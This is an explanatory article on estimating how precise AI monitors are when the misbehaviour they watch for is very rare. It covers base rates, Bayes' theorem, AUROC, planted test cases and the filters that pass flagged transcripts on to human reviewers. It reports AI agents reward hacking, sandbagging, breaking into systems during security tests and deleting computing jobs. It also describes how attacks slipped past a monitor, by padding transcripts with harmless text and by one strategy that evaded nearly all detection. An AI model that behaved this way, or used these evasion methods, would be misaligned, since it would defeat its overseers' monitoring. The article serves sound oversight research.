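# Estimating the precision of AI monitors when the misbehavior they watch for is extremely rare

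## What precision measures and why rarity makes it hard to estimate

An AI monitor is a classifier, often a language model, that reads the activity of an AI system or its users and scores it for signs of misbehavior. AI companies use monitors to check the work of their own coding agents and to look for misuse, such as fraud, in customers' conversations. When a score passes a set threshold, the monitor flags the activity, and usually a reviewer then reads the transcript. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it indicates how seriously the reviewer should take each one.

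Much of the misbehavior that developers most want to catch is extremely rare. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases like those in which some of its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which comprised seven runs, and nothing else as severe. If each run counts as one transcript, that is one known case for every 1.3 million or so first-stage flags. A ratio this low is unsurprising because the first scan looked only for things like public web addresses, but it gives an idea of how rare real cases can be.

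### Four counts

All the basic measures depend on whether the monitor flags each item and whether the item is a real case of the misbehavior. Deciding whether it is a real case requires a label, a judgment that is treated as true in the estimate. Labels usually come from an audit, in which people check a sample of items more carefully than the monitor can. Suppose a monitor screens a million items, of which 1,000 are real cases, and every label is known.

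| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign items | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all items that are real cases, here 1 in 1,000. Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases, here 900 of 10,890, or about 8%.

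The names of these measures vary between fields. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model monitors, reports a "miss rate", which is one minus recall, and a "false alarm rate", which is the false-positive rate. Each is calculated from a single row of the table. If real cases became ten times rarer, the counts in the top row would shrink, but their proportions could stay the same. Precision is calculated from a column, which includes counts from both rows, so it changes whenever the relative sizes of the rows change.

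### Bayes' theorem and the odds form

Bayes' theorem makes that dependence explicit. The chance that a flagged item is a real case equals the chance that an item is both real and flagged, divided by the chance that it is flagged at all. Since a flag can land on a real case or on a benign item, the denominator has two parts:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

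The chance that a flag is false has the same denominator, with the second part on top. Dividing one chance by the other cancels the denominator and leaves a simpler rule in terms of odds, meaning the chance of something divided by the chance of its opposite:

odds that a flag is correct = (recall / false-positive rate) × odds of the base rate

The term in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. For the monitor in the table it is 90% / 1% = 90, so a flag multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 90. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to 90 to 999, which is a precision of about 8%. At a base rate of 1 in a million, they rise to only 90 to 999,999, a precision of about 0.009%, and a reviewer would check about 11,000 flags for each real case. On a test set in which half the examples are real cases, the same monitor at the same threshold would have a precision of 99%.

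The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare a condition is when judging what a positive result means. In 2000, Axelsson applied this point to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which begins with a medical example. In the example, a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

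Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces about one false alarm a day. Precision is then about 66% if the detector catches every intrusion, and still about 58% if it catches only 70% of them. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day, and precision is roughly 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness much more than missed intrusions do. He also thought a security officer would soon learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false, even if there was time to check them all.

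By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio must be about a million for half of all flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 in a million. With 90% recall, that requires a false-positive rate of about 9 in 10 million. Perfect recall would raise the allowable rate only to about 1 in a million.

With more ordinary error rates, precision is middling even when the misbehavior is much more common than that. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, want evaluators of defences against deepfake fraud to state the base rate they assume. In their example, 1 interaction in 1,000 is an attack and the defence correctly passes 99.9% of benign interactions, which gives a precision of 47.4%. That precision implies a recall of 90%, so the defence is equivalent to the monitor from the table with a tenth of the false positives. Its flags are still wrong slightly more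 often than right.

Some common summary scores, such as the AUROC, don't account for the base rate. The AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen real case higher than a randomly chosen benign item. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors of AI agents that attackers had redirected through planted instructions. One detector had a fairly high AUROC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions under attack, its precision at a threshold set on training data was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one.

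### What to fix before computing anything

A precision figure is specific to the unit, period, population and definition of a real case used to calculate it. Changing any of these can change the figure a lot, even if the monitor stays the same.

The unit may be a message, a session or an agent's whole run. The base rate depends on this choice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. The error rates change with the unit too. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that Abbasi and colleagues also tested, flags a whole run if it flags any single step. Under such a rule, a 1% false-positive rate per step becomes a 63% false-positive rate for a benign run of 100 steps if the errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster,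 which would lower the figure. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem, and in his own example he treated ten log records as one event.

The measurement period matters partly because it affects which users count as real cases. A user who shows signs of distress once a year counts in only one of 52 weekly figures but in every annual figure. Behavior also changes over time, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may shift materially as its users, definitions and measurement methods change, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

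Precision depends on the kinds of benign items in the population as well as the base rate, because some benign items are much easier to mistake for misbehavior than others. Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of hard negatives, which are benign sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A company that measures precision on office assistants and then uses the same monitor on its security researchers, whose legitimate work resembles hacking, should expect a different precision.

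Precision also depends on what counts as a real case. Flagging a synthetic voice in a harmless call is correct for a deepfake detector but a false alarm for a fraud monitor. Ho and colleagues propose judging the whole interaction instead of the audio or video clip, and counting a success only when the defence stops the harmful action in time, so a warning that arrives after the victim has paid doesn't count. Even with written definitions, some disagreement remains. When clinicians judged for OpenAI whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

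### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

An audit checks only a sample of flags, and another sample would have given a somewhat different estimate of precision. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that would cover the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If reviewers check 100 randomly chosen flags and find 8 correct, the estimate of precision is 8% and the 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 15%, with small differences between methods. The interval accounts only for random variation between samples, so the true value can easily lie outside it if reviewers mislabel items or next month's traffic is different.

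With rare misbehavior the usual result of a random sample is no real cases at all, and there is a handy rule for that situation. Suppose the true rate is p and reviewers draw n items at random. The chance that none is a real case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make an empty sample less likely still. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

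upper bound ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. If 3,000 random items contain no real cases, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Bounding the rate at 1 in a million takes 3 million items with no real cases. The rule also applies to false positives. To show that a monitor meets the false-positive rate of 9 in 10 million from the earlier example, a developer would have to run it on about 3.3 million benign items and see no flags.

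Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature back to 1975. The same review notes that the rule can suggest a higher frequency for an unseen side effect than the real one, so 3/n should be treated as a ceiling, never as an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients a trial followed, for how long, and how thorough its detection methods were. Thoroughness matters for AI monitors too, because the rule's derivation assumes that reviewers would recognize a real case if they saw one. A sample of 3 million items proves little if the reviewers would have missed the misbehavior.

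### Labels for precision and labels for recall

Precision and recall are fractions with the same numerator, the number of real cases that the monitor flagged. The denominator of precision is the number of flags, which we can count from the monitor's log without labeling anything. The denominator of recall is the number of real cases, including those the monitor missed, which are not labeled or separated from the other unflagged items.

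Once a monitor is running, its owner can estimate precision directly by labeling a random sample of its flags. The standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is √(precision × (1 − precision) / n) for n labeled flags. The formula doesn't include the base rate, and with 100 labeled flags the standard error is at most 5 percentage points.

Recall is a different matter. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, worked out what it costs to estimate recall by labeling items drawn at random from all traffic. For a standard error of w, the number of labels needed is about

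recall × (1 − recall) / (w² × base rate)

With a recall of 90% and a standard error of 5 points, the formula without the base rate gives 36, the number of real cases the sample must contain. Dividing 36 by the base rate gives the number of random items reviewers must label to find that many cases, which is 36,000 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 36 million at 1 in a million. Marchant and Rubinstein point out that at the second rate, reviewers should expect to label a million items to find one real case.

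A small sample of unflagged items gives weak evidence about recall. If reviewers label 3,000 of the 989,110 unflagged items in the table, the sample will probably contain none of the 100 missed cases. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged items could still be real cases, which is about 990 of them. Since the monitor caught 900 cases, recall could then be as low as 48%, although it is actually 90%.

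Rarity can still limit how well an audit of flags estimates precision. At a base rate of 1 in a million, the monitor in the table has a precision of 0.009%, and an audit of 100 flags will almost certainly find no real case. Reviewers can then conclude that precision is below about 3%, so most flags are false alarms, but they can't tell how far below 3% it is. A much better monitor, with 50% precision at the same base rate, raises fewer than two flags per million items. Labeling 100 of its flags takes little work, but collecting them requires about 55 million items of traffic, which may take a long time.

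Before deployment there are no flags from real use to audit, so a developer can only project precision by putting recall and the false-positive rate from tests, along with an assumed base rate, into Bayes' theorem. Abbasi and colleagues use the same formula, assuming that only the mix of attacked and benign sessions changes and that the scores within each group keep their distribution. The formula corrects exactly for a change in the base rate alone, called a prevalence shift, if the new base rate is known. Usually it isn't, and errors in the base rate and the false-positive rate multiply. For example, the monitor in the table has a projected precision of 8%. If the false-positive rate in real use could be half or double the tested value, and the base rate could be ten times lower or higher than assumed, the true precision could be anywhere from under half a percent to 64%.

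## Evidence from labelled test sets, converted to the deployment base rate

The recall and false-positive rate used to project precision usually come from a labelled test set, a collection of transcripts already sorted into misbehavior and benign activity. Test sets contain far more misbehavior than real traffic, because a set with one real case per 10,000 items would be almost useless for measuring recall. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or malfunctioning agents. In the test sets that mixed both kinds of item, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

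Precision on a labelled test set depends heavily on the share of real cases its builders included. When half the items are real cases, the base-rate odds are 1, so precision = recall / (recall + false-positive rate). A monitor that flagged items at random would have a precision of 50% on such a set. To estimate precision in deployment, a developer keeps the measured recall and false-positive rate and replaces the test set's odds in the odds formula with the odds of the deployment base rate.

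### Three benchmarks at 1 in 10,000

*AutoMonitor-Bench* pairs 1,505 examples of misbehavior with matching benign responses, for 3,010 samples in total. The misbehavior includes insecure code, answers slanted to agree with the user, and tricks that satisfy a task's scoring without doing the task. The paper tested 22 language models as monitors and found miss rates from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the better ones, missed 15% of the misbehavior and flagged 36% of the benign responses when asked for a simple yes or no. That gives a precision of 70% on the benchmark, where half the samples are misbehavior. The likelihood ratio is only 85 / 36, or about 2.4, so at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 the precision would be 0.024%, or one real case in about 4,200 flags.

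Changing the prompt didn't help much. When Gemini also had to quote evidence, its miss rate fell to 7% but its false-alarm rate rose to 58%, which lowered the likelihood ratio to 1.6. Across the four models with reported results for three prompt styles, the ratio stayed between 1.5 and 2.4. These were mostly inexpensive models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to the best current monitors.

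METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, built a test set called MALT from longer and more realistic work. It has 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. Some contain reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring, or sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation, and at that rate its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. About 95% of the reward-hacking monitor's flags would be correct if half the runs were reward hacking, but only about 0.17% would be correct if 1 in 10,000 were.

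*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is unusual in reporting precision at an assumed deployment base rate. Its monitors read the early, innocent-looking steps of a plan and predict whether the plan will end in something unethical. The assumed base rate, 8%, comes from studies of how often users send malicious queries to chatbots. The paper acknowledges that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave, but calls it the closest proxy.

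Readers can convert a reported precision to another base rate. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, had a recall of 73% and a precision of 89.2% at the 8% base rate. A precision of 89.2% means odds of about 8.3, and dividing by the base-rate odds of 8 / 92 gives a likelihood ratio of about 95. Dividing the recall by this ratio gives a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds become 95 / 9,999 and precision falls to 0.9%.

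| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 2 | At 1 in 100 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mixed misbehavior | 85% | 36% | 70% | 2.3% | 0.024% |
| Best MALT monitor, reward hacking | 87% | 5% | 95% | 15% | 0.17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, unethical plans | 73% | 0.8% | 99% | 49% | 0.9% |

The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. When tools are tested on the same task, their order by precision at their chosen thresholds is the same at every base rate, although each tool's precision changes greatly. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations for errors, shows this by varying the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, GPT-5.1's precision was 4%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flagged were fine.

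### What the conversion assumes

The conversion is exact only if real cases and benign items each keep the distribution of scores they had in the test, and only their proportions change. This is called a pure prevalence shift, or label shift.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked the conversion on financial data. Their detector searched stock-index futures prices for sudden moves that might mark an economic announcement, and they used official records of announcement times to tell which detections were real. On three pools of candidate times with base rates of 100%, 82% and 10.5%, the detector's precision was 100%, 91% and 18%. Bayes' theorem predicted 17.7% for the third pool, while averaging the precision from the first two would have predicted 95.5%, over five times too high.

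That prediction was more accurate because it used the recall measured in the third pool, about 66%. With the first pool's recall of 90%, the formula would have predicted about 23%. This is still far closer to the actual precision than 95.5%, but it shows that recall doesn't always carry over from one pool to another. The first pool also shows why a test needs plenty of benign items. It had none, so precision was bound to be 100%, even though the detector's false-positive rate was about 36%.

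There are good reasons to doubt that misbehavior looks the same in a labelled test set as it does in deployment. MALT has 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, but METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging and had to prompt models to produce them. METR warns that these prompted examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging could be much subtler. The next section covers the problems with planted cases like these. Training a monitor on known examples can also widen the gap between its performance on the test set and in deployment. *AutoMonitor-Bench* reports that fine-tuning a small model on insecure code cut its miss rate on new examples of insecure code from 59% to zero, but the fine-tuned model missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks.

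*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combined eleven public datasets related to reward hacking and tested six models as detectors. The four strongest models that could be tested on every source had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower on MALT and another set of long agent transcripts than on the other sources. The sources also differ in task and in how the hacking arose, so transcript length may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a developer who measured recall on the easier sources would overestimate the monitor's recall on agents.

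The effect on precision is easy to calculate when the base rate is very low. The odds formula then reduces to roughly

precision ≈ recall × base rate / false-positive rate

as long as the result is small. If recall in deployment is half what the test suggested, precision is about half as well. An error in the other direction is less of a concern, because recall can't exceed 100%. A test that finds a recall of 80% can understate the true figure by at most a quarter.

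### Easier and harder benign items

The false-positive rate can be wrong by a much larger factor, because the mix of benign items in real traffic may be very different from the mix in the test set.

Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, the released monitor from the previous section, with Claude Sonnet 5.5. With the same prompt and decision rule, it flagged 3.8% of the benign runs in one benchmark and 31.3% in another. Recall was nearly identical, at 88% and 87%. At a base rate of 2%, these results imply a precision of 32% on the first benchmark and 5.4% on the second. Neither benchmark is a sample of any company's traffic, so a developer has no obvious reason to prefer one figure to the other.

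New tools can have a similar effect. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of tools their detectors had learned to recognize, to imitate an agent that starts using unfamiliar software. With every name hidden, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Sometimes showing the detector an unknown tool during training largely prevented this increase.

It isn't always clear whether a test set is harder or easier for a monitor than real traffic. The benign responses in *AutoMonitor-Bench* answer the same requests as the misbehavior, and many of those requests contain harmful questions or invitations to cheat. Ordinary traffic has fewer such requests, so the same monitors could have much lower false-alarm rates in practice than those above. METR's main results may err the other way, because they compare runs that contain the target behavior only with entirely benign ones. They leave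 out runs with other labels, such as those in which the agent hardcoded a solution or noticed that it was being tested. A deployed monitor would have to handle those runs too.

If a test reports a false-positive rate for each kind of benign item, a developer can weight each rate by that kind's share of real traffic. Suppose a monitor flags 0.01% of ordinary work and 5% of security research, and security research is 1% of traffic. The overall false-positive rate is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.06%, and security research produces more than four fifths of the false alarms. If the test contained no security research, the projected precision at a low base rate would be about six times too high.

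Setting the threshold on one collection of benign items and using it on another causes the same problem. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. One experiment used agents that had received malicious instructions through a tool. Gao used 100 benign cases to set a threshold that should have kept the false-positive rate below 10%, with 95% confidence. On 75 new benign cases, the main probe raised false alarms in 18.7%, and a version that also used the transcript raised them in 20%. Gao calculated that a rate of 18.7% or higher would occur only about 0.2% of the time if both sets came from the same distribution. The two sets probably had different distributions, although both came from the same benchmark.

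A developer can check the false-positive rate without labels by measuring the flag rate, the share of all items that the monitor flags. False positives can't outnumber flags, so when misbehavior is rare, the false-positive rate in deployment can't be meaningfully higher than the flag rate. If a test found a false-positive rate of 5% but the monitor flags 0.2% of live traffic, the benign items in the test were much harder for the monitor than those in deployment. The developer can then use 0.2% instead of 5% as the upper limit.

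### Why a high AUROC is weak evidence

Many papers summarize a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a real case outscores a benign item. AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. Both axes run from 0 to 1, so false-positive rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the width and contribute at most 0.001 to the area. When misbehavior is rare, nearly all the thresholds worth using fall in that range.

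A monitor with a higher AUROC can have much lower precision when misbehavior is rare. In a hypothetical example, one monitor scores 60% of real cases above every benign item but can't distinguish the rest from benign activity, so its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. A second monitor gives 1% of benign items its highest scores, then ranks every real case above the remaining 99%, so its AUROC is 0.99. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the first monitor can catch 60% of real cases with no false alarms. The second can't catch any until it has flagged that 1% of benign items, so its precision never rises above about 1%.

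Real monitors can come close to the second case. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 when scored on individual attempts at a task. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of at most 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the malicious instructions at least once. The two figures use different units, since each case groups up to ten attempts, but a reader would not expect zero detections from the AUROC alone. In another experiment, on predicting whether a model would refuse a request, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false-positive rates. This lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of at most 10%, however, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing by AUROC would therefore have selected the worse probe for that threshold, although Gao treats this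 result as exploratory.

Pooling data from several sources can also inflate a detector's score. If one source has obvious misbehavior and another has obviously harmless transcripts, a detector can score higher by telling the sources apart. Quan and colleagues therefore also report the AUROC within each source, averaged across sources. For their top model, the pooled AUROC was 0.962 and the within-source average was 0.943. Pooling doesn't always raise the score, since the weakest model's average was higher than its pooled figure.

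The AUROC also does not account for the base rate. A test report for a monitor of rare misbehavior is more useful if it gives recall at several low false-positive rates, with the number of false alarms used to estimate each rate.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Suppose a monitor raises 5 false alarms on 10,000 benign test items and has a recall of 80%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million items contain 100 real cases, of which the monitor flags 80. It also flags about 500 benign items, so precision is 80 / 580, or about 14%.

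Five false alarms is a small count. The exact 95% interval for the expected number is about 1.6 to 11.7, or a false-positive rate of 0.016% to 0.117%. The formula gives a precision of 33% at the lower rate and 6% at the higher one. This range doesn't include uncertainty about recall or the base rate, and it is valid only if the test items perfectly resemble deployment.

To include the other sources of error, it is easiest to work with the logarithm of the odds. The formula multiplies and divides three quantities, so their logarithms add, and if the errors are independent, so do their variances:

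variance of ln(odds) ≈ (1 / real cases caught − 1 / real cases tested) + (1 / false alarms − 1 / benign items tested) + variance of ln(base-rate odds)

If the 80% recall came from catching 40 of 50 real cases, the first bracket is 0.005 and the second is 0.2, forty times larger. Testing the monitor on more cases of misbehavior would therefore hardly narrow the range, even though 50 is a small sample next to 10,000.

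If the developer is 95% confident that the assumed base rate is within a factor of three of the truth, that uncertainty adds about 0.31 to the variance of the log odds, for a total of 0.52. The standard deviation is then 0.72. Multiplying and dividing the estimated odds by e^(1.96 × 0.72), or about 4.1, gives a 95% range for precision of about 4% to 40%. The approximation is rough with only five false alarms, but it shows how much each source contributes to the uncertainty.

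The second bracket depends much more on the number of false alarms than on the number of benign items. For the standard error of the false-positive rate to be a tenth of the rate itself, the test needs about 100 false alarms, which at this monitor's rate means testing 200,000 benign items. The items also need to be reasonably independent. Ten attempts at one task, or a hundred messages from one user, may all trigger the same false alarm, and the formula would then give too narrow a range.

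A test with no false alarms can mislead, because the simple calculation gives a precision of 100% at any base rate. *PreAct-Bench* reports a precision of 1.000 for GPT-5.4, which implies that the model flagged no benign plans. If the benchmark had 1,000 benign plans, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the model's false-positive rate at 0.3%. With that bound and the model's recall of 69%, precision would be at least 95% at the benchmark's 8% base rate, but the lower bound would fall to about 2% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Abbasi and colleagues handled a similar result better. One of their detectors flagged none of 825 benign runs, and they reported a lower bound of 0.771 at a 2% base rate alongside the precision of 1.000.

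By the same reasoning, Gao calculated that at least 59 independent benign cases are needed to support a threshold with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. One of Gao's four experiments had only 23, so Gao set no threshold and reported no detection rate for it. The 3.3 million benign items from the previous section are enough to show a false-positive rate below 9 in 10 million only if the monitor flags none of them. If it flags one, about 5.3 million are needed. By comparison, *AutoMonitor-Bench* has 1,505 benign samples, and MALT has 1,014 human-reviewed benign runs.

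MALT also has 8,229 runs that METR presumed to be benign without reviewing them, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. Including these runs would enlarge the sample but make the measured false positive rate unreliable. If the mislabelled runs contained the behavior that the monitor looks for, a monitor with 87% recall would flag about 5% of the supposedly benign runs even if it made no false alarms. METR reported its monitor results on the reviewed runs only. Real traffic, the only plausible source of 3 million benign items, has the same problem. At a base rate of 1 in a million, a sample that size would contain about three real cases, so someone would have to check every flag before counting it as false.

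### When the base rate is unknown

All these conversions need a base rate, which test sets don't provide. METR says the frequency of labels in MALT is not a meaningful estimate of the base rate because of how it chose which runs to review. Published rates may also be for the wrong unit. *HALLMARK* cites a finding that 53 of 4,841 papers at a 2025 conference had citation problems, but the conversion needs the share of individual citations with problems, which must be lower.

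It is tempting to estimate the base rate from the monitor's own flags. The flag rate is recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate). Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests, and machine-learning researchers call it the adjusted count. It works well when the condition is common. With a recall of 80%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a base rate of 5%, the flag rate is 4.95%, and the formula recovers the 5% base rate. If the false-positive rate were really 1.2% but the formula still used 1%, the estimate would be 5.2%, which is close enough for most purposes.

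When misbehavior is rare, the formula subtracts the false-positive rate from a flag rate that is nearly equal to it. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the monitor with 5 false alarms in 10,000 would flag 5.8 items per 10,000. If its false-positive rate is exactly 5 per 10,000, the estimated base rate is correct. But the test result is consistent with false-positive rates from 1.6 to 11.7 per 10,000, which give estimated base rates from about 5 in 10,000 to about minus 7 in 10,000. Setting negative estimates to zero removes the impossible values but adds no information. To reduce the standard error to about an eighth of the true base rate, the developer would have to test about 5 million benign items.

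Even a test that large can't fix a difference between the test and deployment. If the false-positive rate rose from 5 to 5.8 per 10,000 because users took up a new kind of harmless task, the formula would report that misbehavior had doubled. The problem carries over to precision. When the false-positive rate is much smaller than recall, combining the estimator with the odds formula gives approximately

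precision ≈ 1 − (false-positive rate / flag rate)

Here the estimate is 1 − 5 / 5.8, or 14%. A 16% error in the false-positive rate is enough to bring the estimate to zero.

Saerens and colleagues proposed a method in 2002 that uses all the scores instead of a single threshold. The monitor must give each item a probability of being a real case, calibrated on the test set. The method starts with a guess at the deployment base rate and multiplies each item's original odds by the ratio of the guessed base-rate odds to the test set's base-rate odds. It then averages the adjusted probabilities to get a better guess and repeats until the guess stops changing. This is an example of expectation-maximization (EM), a general technique for finding the most likely value of an unknown quantity.

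The EM method can get more information from detailed scores, but it relies on the same assumption and fails in much the same way. In a million items with 100 real cases, the method averages over 999,900 benign items. If slightly more of them get high scores than in the test, it counts the excess as misbehavior. Good calibration is also hard to achieve. METR asked its monitors for scores from 0 to 10 and found that they rarely used the values in between. When a monitor gives only two scores, the EM method produces the same answer as the adjusted count, with negative values replaced by zero.

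A developer with no better source for the base rate can report precision over a range of base rates, as *HALLMARK* does, or give the break-even point, at which half of the monitor's flags are correct. This is where the odds of misbehavior equal the false-positive rate divided by recall. For the monitor above, that is 0.05% / 80%, or about 1 in 1,600. Someone who thinks misbehavior is rarer than that should expect most flags to be false.

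### Changes over time

The base rate can also change after deployment, for example if a new model misbehaves less than the old one or a method of misuse spreads among users. This changes precision even if the monitor and the benign traffic stay the same. The monitor with a precision of 14% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a precision of about 62% if misbehavior became ten times more common, and 1.6% if it became ten times rarer.

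The flag rate can be a poor warning of this. When misbehavior becomes ten times rarer, the flag rate falls only from 5.8 to about 5.1 per 10,000, because most of the flags were already false. Reviewers would find far fewer real cases for almost the same amount of work and might conclude that the monitor had got worse, when the monitored model had improved. A tenfold increase in misbehavior would be easier to see, since the flag rate would rise to 13 per 10,000.

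Averaging over a long period can mislead for the same reason. In the study by Huang and colleagues, 59% of all detections were false, but the rates in the three pools were 0%, 9% and 82%. A monitor's yearly precision could likewise be wrong for every month of the year, and it would be weighted towards the months with the most flags.

If only the base rate has changed, a developer can update an old precision figure by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. But other things tend to change too. People who learn what the monitor catches may switch to methods it misses, and a model update can alter both the misbehavior and the benign work around it. Precision could fall from 14% to 7% because misbehavior is half as common, recall has halved, or false alarms have doubled. The flag rate would nearly double if false alarms doubled, but in either of the other cases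 it would fall only from 5.8 to 5.4 per 10,000.

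## Evidence from planted cases and from forecasts of rare behavior

When misbehavior is very rare, a random sample of traffic contains too few real cases to measure recall or the base rate directly. Developers instead estimate recall by planting artificial examples of misbehavior and counting how many the monitor flags. They can estimate the base rate by measuring how likely a model is to misbehave on a small set of queries and extrapolating to the number of queries expected in deployment.

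### What planted cases measure

A planted case is a transcript constructed to contain misbehavior. A person may write it, or a developer may instruct or train a model to misbehave and record what it does. The developer can make as many cases as the test needs, even if the misbehavior is rare in practice. The share of planted cases that the monitor flags is an estimate of its recall. At 90% recall, 36 cases are enough for a standard error of 5 percentage points, whatever the base rate.

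That standard error applies only to cases of the same kind as those in the test. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives results on several kinds of cases for a monitor that reads the work of Anthropic's internal AI agents and reasons before giving a verdict.

| Planted cases | Share flagged |
|---|---:|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 100% |
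| Agents attempting a hidden side task, without extended thinking | 94% |
| Hard benchmark of attacks | 87% |
| Same benchmark, with 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each attack | 63% |
| Same benchmark, with that much harmless text before and after | 32% |
| Best attack strategy found by a METR staff member | about 0% |

Anthropic considers the 32% result less relevant to its own setup, where the monitor runs many times over one transcript. Even without that result, the table supports almost any value of recall. The recall in the precision formula is an average over real cases, weighted by how often each kind occurs. If the monitor catches 95% of ordinary attempts and none that use the best strategy, recall is 95% when nobody uses that strategy and about 67% when 30% of attempts do. Planted cases can supply the recall for each kind, but the weights are a guess. Anthropic guesses that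 the model would not reliably find the monitor's weak points without being told about them.

### From a flag to a human reviewer

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures that roughly 100,000 transcripts from its internal agents are flagged each week and that people review about 50 of them. Automated filters and summaries largely determine which ones.

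*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of this kind of monitoring from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted transcripts, but a later filter can discard flagged transcripts, and Anthropic doesn't report what share reaches human review.

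Suppose a monitor flags 90% of planted cases, the filters keep 70% of those, and reviewers recognize 80% of what reaches them. The whole system then catches 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, of the planted cases. Someone who saw only the monitor's figure would think the system caught 90%.

The multiplication is correct only if each rate is measured on cases that passed the previous stage. Testing each stage separately on the full set of planted cases can give a different result, because the same subtle cases tend to fail at every stage. Suppose half the cases are obvious and pass every stage, while the subtle half pass the three stages at rates of 80%, 40% and 60%. The average rates are again 90%, 70% and 80%, which multiply to about 50%, but the true end-to-end rate is about 60%. For the subtle cases, which may matter most, it is 19%.

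In one small test of its filters, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of traffic, and the filtering stage surfaced four. The exact 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from 28% to over 99%, so the result is consistent with a filter that misses most real cases. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the later stage surfaced neither, which Anthropic thinks was probably because that stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behavior. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall.

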